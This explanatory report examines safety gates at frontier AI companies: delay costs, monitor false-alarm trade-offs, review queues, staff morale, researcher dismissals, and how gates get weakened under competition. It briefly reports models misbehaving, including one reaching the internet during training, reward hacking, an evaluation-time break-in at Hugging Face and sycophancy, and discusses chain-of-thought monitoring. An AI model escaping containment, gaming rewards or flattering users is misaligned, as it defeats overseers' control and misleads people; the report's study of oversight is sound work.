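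Shareholders can lose more than the victims do. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so an incident that reduced its value by 1% would cost its owners $12.5 billion, even if the direct damage was small. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One company's carelessness can therefore cost its competitors money, so they have a financial interest in how good its gates are.

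Customers also lose out when a model is delayed. If they value the new model at twice what they pay for it, the two-week delay costs them another $96 million in benefits. The break-even point for society on a $10 billion harm would then be about 1.9 points, still much lower than the 9.6 points at which the company would choose to wait if it bore only a tenth of the harm.

The least certain number in such a calculation is the reduction in risk. Nobody knows the chance that a particular model will cause a $10 billion harm, let alone how much a two-week delay would change it. A delay reduces the risk only if people use it to find and fix faults, improve the safeguards or learn that the model shouldn't be released.

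### False alarms and missed dangers

A stricter gate lets less unsafe work through but also stops more safe work. How strict a gate should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often unsafe work comes up.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 research jobs a month, of which 10 are dangerous. On its strict setting, a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous jobs but also stops 2% of the safe ones. On its loose setting, it catches 70% and stops 0.1% of the safe ones. Each false stop costs $100,000 in lost time and computing power. The average monthly results would be:

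| Setting | Dangerous jobs missed | Safe jobs stopped | Cost if each miss costs $50 million | Cost if each miss costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 200 | $45 million | $20.5 million |
| Loose | 3 | 10 | $151 million | $4 million |

The strict and loose settings cost the same when a missed danger costs about $7.6 million. The strict setting is much cheaper if a miss costs $50 million, even though about 95% of its stops are mistakes, while the loose setting is cheaper if a miss costs $1 million. A researcher whose job is wrongly stopped sees only the false alarm, so a sensible monitor can easily get a bad reputation.

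The same reasoning applies to a single alert. If a false stop costs $100,000 and a missed danger costs $50 million, staff should stop the job whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 500. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm reflects a similar view that a missed danger costs far more than a false stop.

A company can reduce both kinds of mistake by investigating more. OpenAI tunes the detectors that use little computing power to catch as much as possible. It accepts many false alarms because each one leads only to a closer look by another model. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the detectors for further review, which shows what they miss. Part of the 20% overhead therefore comes from checks that let OpenAI avoid interrupting researchers every time a detector finds something odd.

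Customers face false stops as well. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that someone using ChatGPT may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A false alarm is more expensive there, because a business may have built a product that depends on the task finishing.

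OpenAI reported that, in its tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't report in that post how often Astra wrongly refused legitimate requests. Without that figure, a customer can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from refusing more often.

Research jobs also stop when Control Room itself fails, which causes false stops unrelated to a model's behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens.

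### Why reviews have long queues

A safety review that takes two days can still delay a project by a month if the reviewers are busy. Cases don't arrive evenly, and some take longer than others. When three arrive at once, the reviewers can't use the hours they had free last week. A team that is nearly always busy has few free hours to catch up.

A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins. It assumes a single team, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary a lot:

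average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of its time that the team spends on reviews. For a two-day review, the waits are:

| Share of time the team is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days |
| 80% | 8 days |
| 90% | 18 days |
| 95% | 38 days |

When a review team goes from being busy 90% of the time to 95%, the wait for a review more than doubles. A manager who judges the team by how busy it is will therefore make every other team slower.

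Early advice can shorten the queue by preventing failed reviews. Suppose six new cases arrive every 20 working days and each takes two days to review. The review team is busy 60% of the time, and the average wait is three days. If a third of all submissions fail and come back, the team must do nine reviews instead of six. It is then busy 90% of the time, the average wait rises to 18 days, and each returned case waits again. An adviser who tells teams at the planning stage what evidence they will need could save far more time than the advice takes.

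Another remedy is to match the review to the risk. Suppose five of those nine reviews are simple ones that take just over a day each, and the other four take three days each. If automated tests can replace the simple reviews, the review team is busy 60% of the time, and the average wait for a serious case falls from about 18 days to four and a half. Someone has to check that teams aren't describing risky work as simple to avoid the queue.

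Reviewers can also examine a project in stages, so that for the final decision they need to look only at what has changed. A small experiment can start while they are still considering the larger run. But each stage adds a review, and if each review has its own queue, the total wait may be longer. Long waits also encourage teams to submit large bundles of changes, as DORA found in ordinary software.

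Changing the order of the queue helps some teams and delays others. OpenAI was probably right to put safety and alignment jobs first in August, because their results could help release other jobs, but capability researchers had to wait longer.

OpenAI now requires safety cases for research jobs involving agents, which has added to its reviewers' work. The load may be manageable if many similar jobs can share one case. OpenAI hasn't said how many cases its reviewers handle or how long teams wait. An extra reviewer at $1 million a year would cost far less than a two-week delay at $96 million, but the company would have to find someone able to do the work.

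### What gates save

A gate saves money when it finds a fault before the company spends more time and compute on the work. Anthropic lost only three days of training in February because it noticed reward hacking early. In September, OpenAI abandoned a model that had reached the internet during training, and lost whatever it had spent on that model. A containment test that found the gap before the run began might have saved the model and shortened the 11-day pause that followed.

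The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case where a check would probably have been worth its cost. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident. Nobody outside the company has verified this, but if it is right, OpenAI had adequate safeguards and hadn't applied them to that evaluation. Suppose the evaluation used $1 million of inference and monitoring added 20%. Spending that extra $200,000 would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $96 million delay by more than about 0.2 percentage points, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

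Gates can also spare a company the cost of withdrawing a product, investigating an incident and defending itself in court. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An investigation takes senior engineers away from other work, and withdrawing a model can disrupt customers who have built products around it. OpenAI faced some of these costs after the GPT-4o update.

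OpenAI and Anthropic have not published an estimate of what their gates have saved. Such an estimate would be hard to make because there is no record of any lawsuits the gates prevented. A company could measure part of the saving by recording when it found each fault, how much compute the affected work had used by then and how much of that work it had to repeat. After a year, it could use those records to check whether faults its gates caught early wasted less compute than faults it found after a model was in use.

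## What do gates do to staff morale?

A gate can spoil a team's plans and put the people who enforce it at odds with their colleagues. No published study has measured staff morale at an AI company before and after a gate stopped work. The evidence comes from employees' public statements, often made as they left, and from older research on hospitals, factories and offices.

### Teams that have to wait

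An engineer whose feature is running late can usually do something about it, such as dropping part of the feature or working a weekend, but she has much less control over a safety hold. In August 2026, an OpenAI researcher with a blocked job had to wait for other people to build secure environments and decide whose work would move into them first. The researcher may also have promised results to colleagues who were relying on the original date.

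Some blocked work never resumes. In September, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and abandoned another model partway through training. *Man's Search for Meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) tested how people react when their work comes to nothing. The researchers paid 40 students to build small Lego figures, paying slightly less for each new one. For half the students, the experimenter kept the finished figures on the desk. For the rest, he took each figure apart while the student built the next. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2, although both were paid on the same scale.

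A shelved model is less of a waste than a dismantled toy, because later models can reuse its code, data and lessons. Managers can probably limit the discouragement by showing a team how later models used its work.

Blocked staff can also come to resent the reviewers, even when the gate is good. The strict monitor in the earlier example wrongly stopped 200 of 10,000 research jobs a month and correctly stopped between nine and ten. If 1,000 researchers split those jobs equally, each would be wrongly stopped about 2.4 times a year but would have a dangerous job caught only about once in nine years. A company can counter the bad impression this leaves by telling all its researchers about the dangerous jobs the monitor catches.

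In public, though, blocked staff have said little that sounds resentful. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its employees had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Mowshowitz quotes the employee who posts as roon, who called it a "well loved system" but thought its removal "bodes quite well for safety" despite the loss to internal work. But this is one post by someone who often writes publicly about his employer, and an engineer who was furious about losing the model would have had good reason to keep quiet.

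### The people who refuse

Gates can also lower the morale of safety reviewers. When reviewers stop a project, everyone on it knows who is responsible, and if nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the stop was necessary. If they approve a project that later causes harm, they share the blame. They may also object to a launch, be overruled, and still have to help with it.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is the best-known example of this strain. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time and had "reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that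 they weren't sure when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

Leike complained mainly about resources and priorities. His team studied future systems and had no gate of its own, so his case is better evidence about having responsibility without power than about the stress of using a veto.

Transformer counted eight recent departures among employees known for their concern about safety, including Leike's. Two of them were researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks, so the count doesn't show that all eight quit in protest. Daniel Kokotajlo did, having lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, and he said he gave up shares to be free to criticise it. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. They may have had many reasons for leaving, but OpenAI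 still lost specialists who could have reviewed its models.

Being ignored is discouraging too. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring in 2026 were ignored. Outside security researchers found flaws that exposed staff communications and could have exposed ChatGPT users' conversations. They told the New York Times, in an article that the Pan-African News Wire republished, that OpenAI also disregarded their reports at first.

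Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he resigned in February 2026, also described strain like that at OpenAI. In his farewell letter he said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) quotes him on constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, and he was worried about more than AI, so the letter can't be treated as a judgment of Anthropic's gates.

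### David Robinson and the pace of launches

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw reports for 12 frontier launches. That averages about one launch every 15 weeks. The pace was faster by September 2026, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

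Suppose a team needs three weeks to run the tests and write the report for each launch. This work takes up a fifth of the team's time if launches come every 15 weeks, and three-fifths if they come every five weeks. The faster schedule leaves the team much less time to improve the tests or recover from the last launch.

Robinson resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted AI companies to use more of the safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to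 show, before anyone builds more capable models, that they will behave well when unobserved.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was working more with outside evaluators and catching bad behaviour earlier in training. By then it had paused training and withheld a model, but most of its pauses in 2026 followed an incident, which is close to Robinson's complaint. His essay is strong evidence that an experienced insider found the gates too weak and the pace too fast, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed.

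### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models by reading their chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, which would in effect have been a blocking rule for the whole industry.

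The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff suspected that the three researchers had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

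The two sides disagree about almost everything that matters:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Korbak and Balesni believe it was because of their safety work | They broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| What explanation did they get? | Nothing in writing, and no details of what they had mishandled | It generally keeps employment matters private |
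| Was their contact with outsiders proper? | Yes. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The company hadn't approved Signal, though this wasn't the only reason |
| What about Wang's access to an executive's email? | OpenAI gave it as the reason for firing her. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

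All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The leaders didn't say what the breach was.

Nobody outside the company can settle this from the published facts. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it can't check what employees have shared if the messages delete themselves. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the authorities had recently arrested someone accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. But a wish for privacy only explains why OpenAI would say little to the public. If the researchers are right that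 the company didn't tell them what they had done either, it needs a better explanation, such as legal advice or a need to protect the investigation.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz observes that in that case, Aschenbrenner says the company told him explicitly which action it fired him for.

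The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Korbak later said he was hearing the same thing from people still there, though he has an interest in the dispute and his evidence is second-hand. OpenAI says that staff argue about safety every day and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to say less to outsiders.

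This could weaken a gate directly, because outside evaluators depend on employees to explain how the systems work. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic did something like this when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access". It told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, including model architectures. Employees might think the list of exceptions is too long, but they know what it covers.

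### Why people keep quiet

Fear of speaking up is common in ordinary workplaces. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one important problem they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. The sample was small, but these employees felt this way even without the threat of a leak investigation.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, uses the term psychological safety for a shared belief that a team won't punish people for admitting mistakes or asking awkward questions. The idea grew out of her 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-run units to have fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors, and the rates varied about tenfold between units. She thought nurses in the better-run units were more willing to report mistakes. The study suggested this explanation but, with only eight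 units, couldn't prove it.

Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples from later research and found a correlation of about 0.5 between psychological safety and sharing information. That is a strong correlation for this kind of research, but most of the studies were surveys, and sharing information freely may itself make teams feel safer.

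Edmondson's hospital result means that a fall in concerns reported at a safety gate could be bad news. If an AI company received 40 warnings from staff in one quarter and 10 in the next, it might have fixed most of its problems, or it might have frightened people into silence.

### A letter from the staff

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Mowshowitz reports that Wang later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies.

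Her guess implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. If she is roughly right, the letter shows that support for slowing down goes well beyond the few people who resign and write essays. But it can't show what the other 90% think. Some may agree but fear for their careers, while others may strongly oppose the letter or never have seen it. A survey of 400 randomly chosen employees would measure typical opinion better, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, provided nearly all of them answered.

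Two earlier letters show different problems with such lists. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half the signatories of a 2024 letter demanding protection for AI whistleblowers withheld their names, so others who agreed may not have signed at all. In November 2023, about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return as chief executive, but some may have felt they had to sign because nearly all their colleagues were doing so.

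The 2026 signatories also asked for limits shared across companies, not a gate inside one company. An engineer could want every company to slow down together and still resent a rule that stops only her own team while rivals carry on. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September Altman was discussing, at a staff meeting, a coordinated pause with other companies. The letter is therefore better evidence of support for shared limits than of goodwill towards reviewers.

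### What makes a restriction acceptable

People often care about whether a decision was made fairly, as well as whether it went their way. Psychologists call this fairness of process procedural justice. Colquitt and colleagues (2001) combined 183 studies of fairness at work and found that procedural justice had a correlation of about 0.6 with both job satisfaction and commitment to the employer, after correcting for measurement error. Much of this evidence comes from surveys, in which contented employees may judge their employer's procedures more kindly.

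Jerald Greenberg (1994) ran an experiment at a company that was about to ban smoking at work. He varied how fully the announcement to 732 clerical workers explained the reasons for the ban and how much concern it showed for the people affected. A fuller explanation and greater concern each made employees more willing to accept the ban. Heavy smokers liked it least, but a full and considerate announcement improved their opinion the most. Greenberg measured attitudes straight after the announcement, so the effect may have faded once people had to go without cigarettes.

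Teams blocked by a safety gate are in the same position as the heavy smokers. They will be more annoyed if the company tells them only that a run has "failed review" than if it names the failed test, explains the danger and acknowledges the missed deadline.

A chance to be heard also helps. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 students a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who commented too late thought it fairer than those who couldn't comment. A manager could exploit this by holding consultations that never change anything, but staff would probably notice after a few rounds, and the meetings might then do more harm than good.

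The third common element is consistency. If a senior executive's favourite project gets a waiver and a junior team's project doesn't, the junior team has good reason to think the rule depends on status. OpenAI's requirement that every research job involving agents have an approved safety case helps because it covers senior people's research too.

A fair process only makes a gate easier to live with. Staff may happily accept a well-explained rule that lets dangerous models through.

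### Too many warnings

People who handle alerts can become so used to false ones that they miss or ignore a real one. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in their patient record system. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. At that rate, three more reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its starting level. Patients who trigger many reminders may also be more complicated to treat, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

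A Boston hospital made one heart ward quieter by changing the default settings on its monitors. Whalen and colleagues (2014) found that audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and that the nurses were much happier with the noise level. They found no harm to patients from the change. The study had no comparison ward, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance.

Reviewers at AI companies face a similar risk of alarm fatigue, although OpenAI reduces it by having another model check warnings from a detector that uses little compute before a person sees them. Fatigue might explain why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some real warnings about faulty training environments, but the company hasn't said how many alerts they were handling. Fatigue is a poor explanation for OpenAI's slow response to an alert in September, because a person began reviewing it almost immediately.

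### How a company could measure the effect

A company planning a new gate should start measuring morale several months before introducing it. It should ask blocked teams and safety staff different questions, because a change that pleases one group may exhaust the other.

| Group | Questions for staff | Figures from company records |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked product and research teams | Did you know the condition in advance? Did anyone explain the decision? Was the delay worthwhile? | Length of each wait, false stops, shelved projects, transfers and resignations |
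| Safety staff | Could you refuse without harming your career? Did anyone answer your last objection? | Overruled refusals, reviews per person, night-time alerts, response times and resignations |

The company should also survey teams that the gate doesn't affect. Suppose average job satisfaction falls from 70 to 60 out of 100 on the blocked teams and from 70 to 66 on the others. Something else, such as bad publicity, probably accounts for four points of the fall, and the gate for about six. With 150 people in each group and typical differences between individuals, the margin of error would be about four points, or somewhat more because people on the same team share a manager and influence one another.

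Surveys of current staff miss people who were unhappy enough to leave, so the company would need to interview former employees as well. An outside organisation should collect and hold the answers, because employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to admit it to their employer.

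## How are gates weakened, and can they hold against competition?

Companies tend to weaken a gate by cutting the testing short, deciding that the rule doesn't cover a particular model, going ahead before the reviewers have finished, or rewriting the rule. They rarely abolish it. Outsiders often learn that a gate has been weakened only because an employee tells them. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, but that may only be because journalists watch them more closely than their rivals.

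### Testing that has to fit a launch date

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had only one week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o, which the company had planned to launch in May. Before testing began, the paper reported, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One insider told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to finish them but conceded that the schedule was squeezed. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

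Both accounts can be true. The testers may have completed every test and still had no time to do anything about a bad result.

A year later the schedule seemed even tighter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI answered that it still put safety first, and pointed to its automated tools and tests of nearly finished models.

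Automation is a good answer for some tests but not for others. A fixed set of questions may take one night, however long the schedule. Red-teamers need time to try things. Suppose a team finds a serious flaw once every 20 working days on average, and its discoveries come at random. Its chance of finding at least one in five days is:

1 − e^(−5/20) ≈ 22%

Over six months, the chance is more than 99%. A company that shortens this kind of testing will find fewer problems even if the model has just as many.

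The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's executives insisted on speed in response to two employees' warnings, but the company later delayed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

### A model outside the rule

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. The model reached ChatGPT a month later. Johannes Heidecke, then the head of safety systems, added that it was no more intelligent than OpenAI's o3, which already had a card, and offered no new ways for people to interact with it.

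That argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model probably can't help someone build a weapon if o3 can't. It is a poor argument about behaviour, because a model can be less capable than its predecessor and still behave worse. SplxAI, a security company, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed misuse more often than GPT-4o did. Ten days after the GPT-4.1 release, OpenAI began rolling out the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

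In its revised Preparedness Framework, published the day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI stopped assessing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models with extra training for a particular use), as TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports. He accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments, though he welcomed the effort it had put into the update.

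### A test without approval

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later resigned from OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard the test used GPT-4 without the board's approval. He said that after the board found out, it did nothing to prevent a wider release.

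Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it said it had investigated further and found that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board hadn't reviewed the test in advance, and said approval came later.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction supports its central claim. Microsoft could skip the board because nothing in its software required the board's approval. A small trial is also easy to see as something less than a release, even though members of the public are using it. OpenAI's Control Room enforces approval for research jobs, which get no output from a model without an approved safety case.

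### Rewriting the rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists several other changes. Anthropic turned a future requirement to protect its model weights against theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also no longer promises to make a written case for safety when a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It kept all the safeguards it already had.

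The old pledge always had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Many people still thought the pledge was firm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times and had invited the reader to hold the company to it.

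Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors kept going, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. The company also thought the old rule discouraged honesty. Staff had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold if doing so could trigger a pause. Any blocking rule has this weakness if its owner also decides when it applies, but Anthropic could also have fixed it by giving that decision to someone else.

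Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

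Rewriting a gate's rule does more lasting damage than granting a waiver, because a waiver lets one model through and leaves a record, while a weaker rule applies to every later model, and those that pass under it aren't recorded as exceptions.

### The problem of waiting alone

A game between two companies illustrates Kaplan's point about competitors. Each has a new model ready and can release it now or spend two weeks making it safer. In this example, with invented figures, being first earns a company $40 million, while being second costs it $100 million in lost customers, staff and investor confidence. Each hasty release also costs both companies $60 million on average, since a serious incident could bring lawsuits and strict new laws for the whole industry.

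The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with company A's first:

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −160, −20 |
| A releases now | −20, −160 | −120, −120 |

Both companies do best if both wait. But if A expects B to release, A loses $160 million by waiting and only $120 million by releasing, so it should release too. Let p be the chance that B waits. Waiting is better for A when:

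−160(1 − p) > −20p − 120(1 − p)

p > 2/3

If A is only 60% sure that B will wait, A will rush its model out, and B may do the same for the same reason. In this version, reliable information about each other could be enough to make both companies wait.

Now suppose being first is worth $80 million instead of $40 million. A then gains $20 million by releasing alone, so A does better to release, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release and each loses $120 million, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. Information alone no longer helps. A penalty of more than $40 million for a hasty release would make waiting the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

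OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work unilaterally in 2026, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

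Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced it, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. These cases suggest that a leading company can withstand a delay of weeks, but they are weak evidence of what a six-month delay would do.

Competition can also strengthen gates. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and that the companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this usually helps, but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that the practices they copy are still far from adequate.

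### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

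The simplest argument for such a clause is that waiting achieves little once a dangerous model is on the market. If criminals can use a competitor's model to write a computer virus, withholding OpenAI's model won't stop them. The clause may also deter rivals. In the second version of the game, B gains $20 million by releasing alone. If B knows that A will follow at once, it can expect to lose $120 million, so it does better to wait. A company that says in advance when it would relax its rule is also less likely to break it secretly.

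Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The main objection is that one careless company can lower the standard for everyone. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a rival released a comparable model with safeguards that scored 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still keep its promise to be more protective. The condition about overall risk would offer only weak protection when several companies apply it separately. If the first dangerous model creates a 2% annual chance of a catastrophe and four other companies each add half a percentage point, each of the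 four can call its contribution small, but together they double the risk to 4%.

Companies can also misjudge each other, since they can't see most of what a rival does. Suppose two companies each release six models a year, and at each of its own releases a company has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its safeguards. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

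A different criticism of Anthropic's policy is that the company gave up its pledge before any rival had forced it to choose. By its own account, the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. They say a report in which a company calls the risk too high and then justifies a release won't have the same effect.

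OpenAI's clause weakens its rule less than Anthropic's rewrite does, because OpenAI has to meet its usual standard until it announces otherwise. Anthropic starts from a lower standard and adopts a stronger one if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. But Anthropic has promised to try to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective at a similar cost, so its policy can also raise standards. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. OpenAI's conditions would be more convincing if someone outside its management had to confirm that they had been met.

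### A public record of waivers

Columbia accident investigators could count NASA's 3,233 waivers because NASA had written them down. An AI company could publish a similar record of each time it passed a gate without meeting the condition, listing the reason, the approver's name, the temporary safeguards and an expiry date. No frontier company appears to do this. OpenAI has promised to announce adjustments under its rival clause, but that would cover only one kind of exception.

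Secrecy is a fair concern, because a waiver could reveal an unfinished product or a security weakness. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for models that companies use internally. It suggests publishing a short or redacted summary and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. People could also check a company's later claims against such a record.

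A list of waivers wouldn't have included GPT-4.1, because OpenAI decided that the model didn't need a system card. The record would therefore also have to cover decisions that a rule doesn't apply. Even then, it would miss any test that nobody submitted for approval, as happened in India. Finding such tests takes someone with access to the company's systems.

### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote, "we will do the same", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

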